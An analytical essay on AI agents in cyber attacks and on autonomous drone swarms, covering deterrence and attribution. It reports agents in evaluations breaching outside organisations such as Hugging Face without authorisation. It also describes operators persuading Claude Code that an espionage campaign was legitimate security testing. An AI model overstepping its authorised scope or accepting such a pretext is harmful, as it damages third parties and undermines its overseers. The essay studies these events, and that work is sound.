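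Most of these operations begin the same way. The intruder looks for a weakness, gets in, collects passwords and moves from machine to machine. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid therefore can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or beginning an attack.

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Rickli and Knappe (2026) stress in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* that people still set the broad goals of today's agents and delegate the work to them.

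### An old move at a lower price

States and criminals have hacked for decades, so an attack run by AI agents is mostly an old move that needs fewer skilled people. In June 2026 the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious hacking were months away from wide availability. Outside experts replied that the models were not a wholly new threat, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The flaws that hackers exploit already existed, and AI lets more people find them, and find them faster.

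When attacks cost less, more targets become worth attacking. Ignoring the risk of punishment, an attack is profitable if the value of the target times the chance of success exceeds the cost. If an intrusion by hired experts costs $20,000 and works one time in ten, only targets worth more than $200,000 are worth attacking. If agents can do the same job for $500 with the same success rate, the threshold falls to $5,000, low enough to include most small companies and clinics. Liz Kendall, Britain's business secretary, warned firms in April that criminals would target ordinary companies of every size (Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*).

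AI agents could let a state break into thousands of different networks at once, with an attack tailored to each. This is the closest thing to a new move for states, because no intelligence agency has the staff to do it by hand.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented real case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

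Human operators chose the targets, and copies of Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value. The operators had persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. They stepped in to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

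Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If staff time were the only limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many intrusions as before.

Outside security researchers doubted parts of this account when it appeared. The report contains no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own networks, and it doesn't explain how Anthropic linked the group to China. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the speed and volume of requests. The figure measures effort, so it gives little weight to choosing a target, which takes little effort but matters a great deal. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, and few of its roughly 30 attempts succeeded.

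Claude was also unreliable. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign is good evidence that AI can do most of the labour in a real operation, but much weaker evidence that AI made the operation more successful than a human team would have made it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a well-translated email to an automated break-in, so such reports are weak evidence of how much agents can do alone.

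### What the tests have found

Controlled tests show agents' abilities more clearly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and allows each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

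In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but a later version solved that too. The table also includes results for Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
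|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| **Cooling Tower** | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI estimates the speed of progress from a separate set of shorter tasks. It measured how long humans take to complete over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It then estimates how long a task can be, in human time, for a model to still succeed at least 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat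 both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

These figures are less certain than they look. Only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can't measure its limit. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which understates what a model can do with more. However, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

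#### OpenAI's Critical level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the AI model Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The flaws in that test were already known and might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones. During the second test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

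OpenAI made this judgement itself, and a model that can do something may not do it reliably. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial testing company Irregular, found that Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the elite category.

#### Zero Energy

AISI's December result, on a cyber range called Zero Energy, is the strongest so far. The range simulates a research company with separate office, management and research networks. AISI planted no route through them, so the agents had to find their own by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

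Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error helped both models by giving them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still no login details. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold, but is weaker evidence of whether they can gain one.

### What simulated networks leave out

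AISI's ranges have had no human defenders. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for or responding to intruders, and some standard Windows protections were off. An agent also lost nothing by setting off an alarm, whereas a real spy who does that may lose months of work and expose the government behind the operation.

AI agents often attack in ways that defenders can notice. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark published in June, before Astra's release, found that the models of the time left warning signs when they faced defences, varied widely between runs and struggled with long chains of steps.

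*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers against an AI defender. Without a defender, the attackers succeeded in 41 to 100% of their tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending a simulated military intelligence network, they took over none of its 15 machines. In a simulated business network, the defender tripled the time the attackers needed and cut the number of machines they took over by 45%.

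Real networks can also be easier to break into than the simulations, because they contain forgotten machines, old software and staff who click on malicious links. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). Attacks by agents can also go undetected. When AISI ran agents against a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity.

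### Who gains from automated discovery of flaws

Attackers and defenders can use the same models to search the same software. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, argues that defenders have gained more so far. They can fix many flaws at once and use AI to watch their networks. They also have the source code, can search it before release, and need to fix a flaw only once to protect everyone who installs the update. Two British pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examines sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its release led to no catastrophe.

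The argument that AI favors attackers rests on the delay in installing fixes. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and fixes reach old or neglected systems slowly or never. An update can also help the attacker, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. If attackers need 30 days to work out an attack from an update and a hospital installs updates after 20, the hospital is safe from that attack. If AI cuts the 30 days to one, the hospital is exposed for 19 days.

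If AI makes both attackers and defenders much better at finding software flaws, attackers could benefit at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Before AI, the defender fixes 10 and the attacker finds 2% of the rest, which gives the attacker 1.8 usable flaws on average. With AI, if the defender fixes 90 and the attacker finds half of the rest, the attacker's average rises to 5. If the defender later fixes 99 and the attacker still finds half of the rest, the average falls to 0.5. This later improvement requires that new code not add flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones.

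The length of the dangerous period depends partly on how long defenders have the best models to themselves. In 2025 AISI found that models anyone could download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. It has since measured a smaller gap, but doesn't claim that downloadable models will match the most recent jumps as quickly. Keeping skill at cyber attacks out of new models would be hard. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks this skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

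Faster discovery also gives states a reason to use software flaws sooner. Secret access to a rival's air defences, or even its nuclear command network, is useful only until the rival fixes the flaw behind it. If the rival's AI has an even chance of finding the flaw within six months, waiting that long halves the expected value of the access. Such access is of little use in bargaining, as Japan's war plans were before 1904, because describing the flaw lets the rival fix it.

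### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026 AI agents broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. States had lost control of cyber weapons before. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya, which Western governments blame on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, but somebody had chosen to launch it.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude also breached outside organisations' systems. Saxe told ChinaTalk that Meta, Irregular and AISI had had similar incidents within about a year. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI reviewed 122 test runs from late July and found 19 unsanctioned actions, a broader category than breaches of real organisations,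 in 10 of them (about 8%).

People had set the agents' goals, as one would expect from Rickli and Knappe's account of today's agents, but nobody had approved the steps that harmed outsiders. Even the owner may not know at first that its agents are behind an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, that its own agents were probably responsible.

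All this happened in peacetime, and the companies involved had strong reasons to cooperate. Suppose instead that, during a crisis, agents from a laboratory in one great power entered the network of an electricity company in another.

#### Why deterrence weakens

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught. They worry that AI will make sophisticated cyber attacks harder to trace and will produce disinformation that hides the culprit. Attacks that no one ordered add a different problem, because the victim may trace an attack to the right place and still not know whether anyone there decided on it.

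Suppose B gains 5 from attacking A and loses 10 if A retaliates. Retaliation then deters B only if ordering an attack raises the chance of retaliation by more than 50 percentage points. Suppose also that B's agents have a 10% chance of attacking A by accident in a given year.

B's AI agents might have a 10% chance of attacking A by accident. If A retaliates against every attack, ordering one raises B's risk of retaliation from 10% to 100%, which is enough to deter B. But A will sometimes punish B for an accident, and might start a war by doing so. To make this less likely, A could accept B's claim of an accident 60% of the time. B then faces a 40% chance of retaliation if it orders an attack and a 4% chance if it doesn't. The difference of 36 percentage points is too small to deter B, so B orders an attack and claims it was an accident.

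Retaliating every time stops deterring attacks too if accidents become common enough. With a 60% chance of an accident each year, restraint lowers B's risk of retaliation only from 100% to 60%. B expects to be punished for something it didn't do, so it has little reason to hold back.

#### Why apology weakens

A government that ordered a cyber attack and one whose AI agents launched it by accident would both say that their agents had malfunctioned. The claim is easy to make, so the attacked government can't use it to tell whether the attack was deliberate. Each false claim that is exposed also makes honest ones harder to believe.

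Some cyber attacks by AI agents may be neither ordered nor accidental. A government could give capable agents loose instructions, avoid checking what they do, and keep whatever they obtain. International law covers only some of these cases. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, private conduct counts as a state's act if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. A state is also responsible for its own organs when they exceed their instructions. An attack by a military AI agent that exceeded its instructions would therefore probably count as an act of the state, while one by a private laboratory's agent probably would not.

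Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence might not work at all against a powerful AI outside human control, since it may not share the incentives that make people fear retaliation. If an agent still has an owner, threats can at least push the owner to be more careful.

### How a state could show that it gave no order

A state's denial that it ordered an attack becomes believable when it comes with evidence that a guilty state would find hard or damaging to provide. The obvious candidate is a laboratory's log of every instruction its agents receive and every action they take. The laboratory can give copies to an outsider as it goes, so that nobody can rewrite the log after an attack. But a complete log of one system doesn't rule out an order that reached another system or came by word of mouth. The log may also reveal secrets that even an innocent state would refuse to show.

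The target and timing of an attack are also evidence of whether it was deliberate. Suppose A thinks that half of all attacks are deliberate, and that four in five deliberate attacks but only one in five accidental ones hit something of military use. A should then put the chance that an attack was deliberate at 80% if it hit a radar network, and at 20% if it hit a website for sharing software. An attacker could pick targets that make the attack look accidental, but would then have to pass up the most valuable ones.

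Reporting an intrusion quickly also helps. An owner that does so before the victim notices, and explains how to shut the agents out, gives up most of what a deliberate attacker would want. The owner can do this only if it knows what its agents are doing, and in July OpenAI didn't. It also helps if governments already report incidents routinely, so that the first report doesn't arrive during a crisis. Britain is considering ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses, but a policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the duty to report might apply only to operators of essential services, not to AI developers.

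An owner can also halt some of its own AI work after an incident, at a loss to itself. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason for stronger safeguards. If a government stopped its own agents and let outsiders confirm that it had, it would give up something an attacker needs.

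Compensation goes further because A no longer has to work out what B intended. If A accepts a claim of accident only when B pays 6, a deliberate attack that gains B 5 leaves B 1 worse off than restraint. B also pays 6 after a real accident, whether or not it was negligent. At a 10% yearly risk of an accident, that averages 0.6 a year, so B has reason to spend up to that much on prevention.

As with the bond in the inspection example, the payment has to exceed what the attacker gains. That is plausible for most peacetime theft and disruption, but no government would agree in advance to a sum that matched the gain from blinding an enemy's defences just before a war.

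## Coordinated attacks by small robots

In a coordinated robot attack, many small robots strike many targets at about the same time. Each robot navigates without a pilot, and the robots divide the targets among themselves. They could reach people, aircraft and buildings directly, whereas AI agents that break into computers can damage only what computers store or control.

A single drone that hits one target is more like a guided missile than a coordinated attack. In a remotely piloted fleet, a person steers each machine, so the size of an attack depends on how many trained pilots the attacker has and whether their radio links hold. The thousands of drones in a light show need no pilots, but they follow precomputed paths and can't react to changes.

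Armed forces use the word "swarm" for a range of abilities. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, the simplest systems only stop two weapons from going for the same target, as Britain's Brimstone missile has done for more than 20 years. In more advanced systems, each drone adjusts to its neighbours by simple rules, like a starling in a flock, while one commander decides what to attack. This could save a great deal of labour, because even a very small drone can need up to six people to fly and maintain it. At that rate, 10,000 drones would need 60,000 people, more than most states or any private group could spare, so autonomy would let most actors launch attacks of a size they can't manage today.

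### How the idea developed

In *Invisible Threats* (2012), the legal scholar Gabriella Blum imagined finding a spider in the shower that might be a real spider, a neighbour's camera or an assassin sent by a business rival. Blum argued that such weapons make violence more likely because they spread easily and let attackers act anonymously from far away. She cited estimates, which she called uncertain, that insect-sized drones would be in operation by 2030. She acknowledged that she mostly left out the defences people would develop.

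In a 2013 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *What is the political equilibrium when insect-sized drone assassins are available?*, the economist Tyler Cowen lists five possible outcomes, from almost no change to a world where prominent people no longer appear in public.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more worried about mass killing. He told Breaking Defense that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction". One person could launch a thousand autonomous drones but couldn't aim a thousand rifles. Russell also helped make *Slaughterbots*, a fictional 2017 video that brought the idea to millions of viewers.

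Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argued that self-improving AI would turn into military AI. In a later paper, *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin concluded that drone swarms alone are unlikely to cause human extinction but could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war. He thought swarms could become a global catastrophic risk under four conditions: general AI arrives late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lag behind, and military powers adopt swarms as strategic weapons against civilians.

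In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they list drone swarms among the likely results. They write that a large hangar could hold as many deadly insect-sized drones as there are people alive, and infer that someone might be able to build them quickly and in secret.

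### The hangar calculation

The claim about volume is correct. If each robot takes up 5 cubic centimetres, 8 billion of them take up 40,000 cubic metres, the volume of a hangar 80 metres long, 50 metres wide and 10 metres high. Wings and packaging need extra room, but even at 50 cubic centimetres each, the robots would fit in the largest hangars ever built.

However, we can learn little about the threat from the stockpile's volume. A rifle cartridge for every person on Earth would take up less space than the robots, and factories already make billions of cartridges a year. Cartridges don't threaten everyone at once because somebody has to carry each one to its victim and aim it. An attacker would still have to make the robots, get them close to billions of people, and have them work on arrival.

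### Whether it could work

#### Energy and flight time

Very small flying machines run out of energy quickly. Flight takes a lot of energy at any size, and the problem gets much worse at small scales, according to *Untethered Flight of an Insect-Sized Flapping-Wing Microscale Aerial Vehicle* (Jafferis, Helbling and colleagues, 2019). Their robot weighed 259 milligrams and flew without a wire for about half a second, under light more than three times as strong as sunlight, according to Hou's *Image of the Day*. *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots*, by Sui, Yue and colleagues, describes a 21-milligram machine that can hover and change course, but it flies only in a magnetic field produced by outside equipment.

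*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most capable insect-sized robots so far, from MIT and Cornell. It weighs 1.29 grams and flies using only its own sensors and processor. The smallest flying robot that could previously do this weighed 18 grams. But the new robot still needs an external power source. Its artificial muscles use 2.04 watts to hover, and the reported flights lasted 7 to 30 seconds.

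Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, roughly doubling the robot's weight. The heavier robot would need at least twice the power, or a little over 4 watts. If one gram of the added weight were a battery storing 720 joules, about as much per gram as larger lithium batteries, the robot could fly for just under three minutes. Tiny batteries usually store less energy per gram, so the actual flight time would probably be shorter.

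*Thrust Regulation Through Wing Linkage Modulation on the Aerobat Platform* (2026) cites an earlier finding that power storage is the main obstacle to autonomous flight at this scale. Larger robots can carry their own batteries. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) describes one with a wingspan of about 60 centimetres. Its designers couldn't shrink it in proportion because its motors, battery and control board did not scale down with the wings.

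Bees show that physics allows much longer flights. They burn sugar, which holds more than 20 times as much energy per gram as the battery in the example. AI-driven research might close some of this gap, but no insect-sized robot in published research comes close to matching a bee's flights.

#### Range and delivery

In three minutes of flight, a robot would cover about 120 metres at the top speed that Hsiao and colleagues recorded, about 0.7 metres a second. At 3 metres a second it would cover about 500 metres, so it could reach any point in an area of 0.8 square kilometres around its starting point. Attacking all of a city of 1,000 square kilometres would then require more than 1,200 starting points.

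Somebody has to bring the robots close to their targets, in vehicles that other people can see and search. Blum expected larger machines to carry the small ones over long distances. Turchin calculated that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which only large cargo ships could deliver. Even if each robot weighed only 2.5 grams, one for every person on Earth would add up to 20,000 tonnes.

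#### Navigation and communication under jamming

Jamming, which drowns out radio signals, can cut a drone off from its pilot, other drones and satellite navigation. A robot that relies on its own sensors avoids this problem but has to find its own way. The MIT and Cornell robot holds its position to within a few centimetres for about ten seconds, and a person with a joystick steered it around obstacles, but crossing a city is much harder.

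Larger drones are further along in development. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose its own target but needed a map drawn by people. A Ukrainian system called Pasika guides drones to an area, where they circle and stay in radio contact until an operator assigns them targets.

Greater autonomy protects an attack from jamming but makes it harder to call off, because a drone without a radio link can't receive an order to turn back. Its owner can set limits beforehand, such as having it switch off after ten hours (an idea Turchin mentions), but can't recall it if the target concedes before then. A swarm of these drones might suit an all-out attack, but once launched it is a poor tool for coercion because the target gains nothing by giving in.

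#### Reliability

Large numbers make up for failures only if the machines fail independently. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 60% chance of reaching its target. If their failures are independent, close to 600 will arrive almost every time. If a shared software error or bad weather instead stops all of them 40% of the time and none otherwise, the average is still 600, but the attacker has a 40% chance of exposing the plot and achieving nothing. Identical robots running identical software are likely to share many of their failures.

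Laboratory results give little idea of how robots would perform in the field. MIT News describes an insect-sized robot that completed ten somersaults in 11 seconds despite wind disturbances. This shows impressive control, but an attack might require robots to work in rain and after months in storage.

#### Mass production and secrecy

Russell thinks that working prototypes are already possible and that the main barrier is mass production. A factory that made a million robots a day would need 22 years to make 8 billion. The world's phone makers ship roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year, so they would need more than six years to make 8 billion phones.

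Turchin also estimated the price of building one drone per person. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and the price of a small camera drone down to $30, for a total of $300 billion, not counting delivery. He assumed a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, or $10 per drone. If production became cheaper, a rich state could afford the weapon long before a terrorist group could.

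MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that AI could make industry grow much faster. They think output might eventually double every few years or even every few months. If the million-a-day factory doubled its output every three months, it would reach 8 billion robots in about 19 months. But by then it would be producing 64 times as much as at the start, and others could learn of the growth from suppliers, satellite images or spies. The industry would therefore be harder to hide than the finished robots, which could fit in a hangar.

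Russell wants a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, with inspections perhaps modelled on those for chemical weapons. He accepts that inspectors could not find everyone who makes a few drones, but thinks they could detect secret mass production. This argument is weaker if similar robots have ordinary uses. Hsiao and colleagues designed their robots with crop pollination in mind, and a country that made billions of robot pollinators could divert some of them to military use with few visible signs.

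#### Defences

Small drones are fragile, and a closed window would stop many insect-sized robots. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military technology, told Breaking Defense that small drones are vulnerable to jamming, microwaves, nets, bullets and other drones, and that people will invest more in countermeasures as the threat grows.

MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think that drones may favour the attacker, because a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it. The attacker can choose where to strike, so the defender has many places to cover. The United States has 4,790 military sites, according to TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb*. If protecting one site cost $5 million, protecting them all would cost about $24 billion, and an attacker would still only need to get through at one. HuffPost's *Operación ucraniana* points out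 that defences also work less well when many drones arrive at once. But a defender can put its most valuable aircraft in hardened shelters and accept more risk elsewhere.

The evidence suggests that an attack on exposed, valuable targets with dozens or hundreds of larger drones is feasible now. An attack on everyone on Earth with insect-sized robots would need large advances in energy storage, navigation and production. It would also need a way to deliver the robots, and nobody has described a convincing one.

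### What drones have done so far

#### The strike on Russian airfields

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian military airfields with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. The operation, called Spiderweb, took 18 months to prepare. According to TechRadar, the SBU brought the drones in as parts, hid the assembled machines in cabins on trucks, and activated them over Russian mobile networks. One of the airfields was in Siberia, about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine.

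A Bulgarian news report, *Русия никога не е била унижавана така* (2026), says that the drones hit four bases and that everyone taking part was in Ukraine at the time. Russia has charged four truck drivers with terrorism. They say they didn't know what they were carrying, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has confirmed this.

Ukraine claims it destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in losses, while Russia admits to 11 aircraft and about $26 million. Ukraine used about three drones per aircraft by its own count, or about 11 by Russia's, against large, stationary targets.

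Autonomy contributed little to this result. SBU officers chose the targets, organised the smuggling and kept the plan secret. Pilots steered the first-person-view drones remotely, using video from onboard cameras, and Zelensky said there were as many operators as drones. The SBU said that when a drone lost its signal, software took over and flew it along a planned route. Full autonomy would have removed the need for more than a hundred pilots and a working phone network, but not for the trucks or most of the preparation.

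Major Rachel Martin, who runs a drone course for the US Army, said Operation Spiderweb proved that an attacker can destroy something of strategic value for little money, according to Dnes.bg's *Операция в Украйна дава стратегически уроци за Запада и дроновете*. The price of the drones understates the operation's cost because it excludes 18 months of work by a capable intelligence service. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, thinks Western forces have more to learn from Spiderweb than from daily drone fighting at the front. Bombers carry part of Russia's nuclear arsenal, so the strike also raised the question of whether small robots could threaten missile launchers.

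#### Later drone warfare

Drones are now ordinary weapons. By March 2026, small four-rotor drones were causing most of the battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times. By then, Iran had also launched thousands of larger drones at cities, airfields and oil facilities in the Middle East. These attacks were large, but they relied mainly on pilots or pre-programmed routes.

Autonomous swarms have stayed small. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first combat success in September 2025 with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator. It says it has since tested swarms of up to 25. These systems already save labour, but they are still far from swarms of thousands of machines that choose their own targets.

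Surprise seems to have mattered more than the drones themselves. *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In "Greatest Hits" Video* (Newdick, 2026) reports the SBU's claim that its drones struck at least 15 parked Russian aircraft in 2025. The Bulgarian report attributes these hits to one SBU unit that used long-range drones against five airfields. If both Ukrainian counts are right, drones launched from just outside the bases hit far more aircraft in a day than that unit's long-range drones did in a year.

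### Why cheaper ways of killing are rarely used

Sceptics point out that anyone who wants to kill can already do so. Blum herself notes that killers in Rwanda murdered 800,000 people in about 100 days, mostly with machetes, and admits that she can't explain why chemical and biological attacks have been so rare. Cowen similarly notes that random attacks in shopping malls and poisoning jars in supermarkets take little technical skill. If people are safe because very few others want to kill them, a new weapon will not change much.

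The reply is that existing methods rarely let an attacker both choose the victim and stay hidden.

| | Usually easy to trace | Often hard to trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker chooses the victim** | Shooting | Small robots, if they work as feared |
| **Attacker can't choose the victim** | Driving a truck into a crowd | Poisoning goods in a shop |

Poisoned goods are hard to trace, but they are no use for killing a particular judge, witness or rival. Someone with a gun can kill a chosen person but will probably be caught. Suppose a potential killer values the death at 10 and being caught at −100. The killer would lose 40 on average if the chance of being caught were 50%, but gain 5 if it were 5%. We therefore can't infer from the rarity of such murders today how many people would commit them if they expected to escape.

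Blum cites Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder a king. She also cites studies suggesting that fear of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Most people also have moral objections to murder, but she observes that if 1% of 7 billion people don't, that is still 70 million people.

But robots might be easier to trace than this argument assumes. Because their range is short, a person or vehicle has to come near the victim, and buying their parts leaves sales records. If the attacker chose a particular victim, investigators can also narrow the search to people with a motive. Even professionals can be caught on camera. Blum notes that cameras recorded almost all of the operation in which Israel's intelligence service killed the Hamas leader Mahmoud al-Mabhouh in Dubai.

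The groups most likely to change their behaviour are those with specific enemies and much to lose if caught, such as governments, criminal organisations and political factions. Groups that kill at random to gain attention have less use for secrecy because they usually want credit.

### Deterring an attacker nobody can identify

On 13 November 2026 about six drones approached RAF Lakenheath, a British air base that American fighter jets use. American jamming helped turn them away, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Six Drones 'Swarmed' a US Army Base In the UK* (2026). The News International's *US forces repel drone swarm at UK airbase in November* (2026) reports that officials suspected a link to Iran, but that neither British nor American personnel recovered any of the drones. With only a suspicion about who sent them, Britain and the United States had a weak basis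 for retaliation.

About a week later, a Russian corvette sank after an explosion in the Libyan port of Benghazi. *Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port* (Höller, 2026) reports that Ukraine openly took responsibility and released videos. Ukraine was already at war with Russia and could gain from showing how far away it could strike. An attacker who wants to make a threat has to be known, at least to the target, so a perfectly untraceable robot is useful for murder and sabotage but much less useful for bargaining.

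If the victim can't tell who attacked, it could threaten to punish every suspect. Suppose B and C are the only states that could attack A. The attacker gains 5, and A responds to any attack by imposing a loss of 10 on both B and C. The first number in each cell is B's payoff.

| | C holds back | C attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **B holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −5 |
| **B attacks** | −5, −10 | −5, −5 |

If B expects C to hold back, B does better by holding back too. If B expects C to attack, B will be punished anyway, so it does better by attacking and taking the 5. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to hold back and also for both to attack, as in Myerson's game of friendly and aggressive players. Threatening to punish every suspect can keep the peace even when A can't tell who attacked, but only while each suspect expects the others to hold back. A must also be willing to punish a state that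 may be innocent, which makes the threat hard to believe.

This could work between two or three governments that watch one another. It fails when thousands of private people have the weapon, because some of them will attack whatever the others do. A third party could also stage an attack to get both B and C punished.

Defences can deter attackers even if the defender couldn't identify them, by making an attack unlikely to succeed. This is called deterrence by denial. Suppose a successful attack is worth five times what the attacker spends preparing it. With a 60% chance of success, the attacker gets back three times its spending on average. If shelters and jammers cut that chance to 15%, it gets back only three quarters of its spending on average.

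Blum also suggests reconsidering what states owe one another when attacks come from their territory. A victim could then hold a government responsible for failing to control its people, without proving that it ordered the attack. The victim would still have to know where the attack came from, and weak states may be unable to police their territory even under threat.

### Cowen's five outcomes

One possibility Cowen raises is that little will change because few people want to be assassins. This is the most plausible outcome for ordinary citizens, who have few enemies willing to kill them. It is less plausible for judges, dissidents and political leaders, whose enemies may be held back mainly by the risk of getting caught.

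Prominent people might also stop appearing in public. Cowen asks how prominent someone would have to be before they withdrew, and whether attackers would then kill the most prominent person still willing to appear. If attackers choose targets this way, each person who withdraws puts the next most prominent in more danger, so everyone hides more than they would if they could decide together. Armed forces already move valuable targets out of reach. The News International reported that the United States removed B-1 bombers from RAF Fairford in September 2026 after a threat linked to Iran.

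Cowen also imagines cities surrounded by devices that destroy drones, though these would disrupt travel and harm starlings. Spiderweb exposed a weakness in this idea, because the drones took off inside Russia. A ring around a city can't stop robots that arrive in a truck and take off downtown. Protecting particular buildings and events is more practical, but it leaves most people unprotected.

He also suggests that only the United States and other wealthy, respectable countries might get the weapon, as he thought had happened with nuclear weapons. Larger drones have already spread beyond those countries. Iran makes them in great numbers, and the Islamic State group has used them as flying bombs. Insect-sized robots could stay with rich states for some time if making them requires specialised factories. Blum expects robotic technology to spread much further, because companies develop much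 of it for civilian customers and anyone can copy the software.

His last possibility is that terrorist groups stay negligible and everyone else holds back for fear of "mutually assured insect destruction". The game with two suspects shows that this could work among a few states. Their restraint would be fragile, because a single unexplained attack could convince each state that the others had stopped holding back.

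The outcome could differ by group, with restraint between major states, heavy protection for leaders and bases, and little change for most other people. Blum adds that people might ask governments to watch everyone more closely, a possibility Cowen doesn't list. That would restore some deterrence by making attackers easier to trace, but it would also let governments track their critics.

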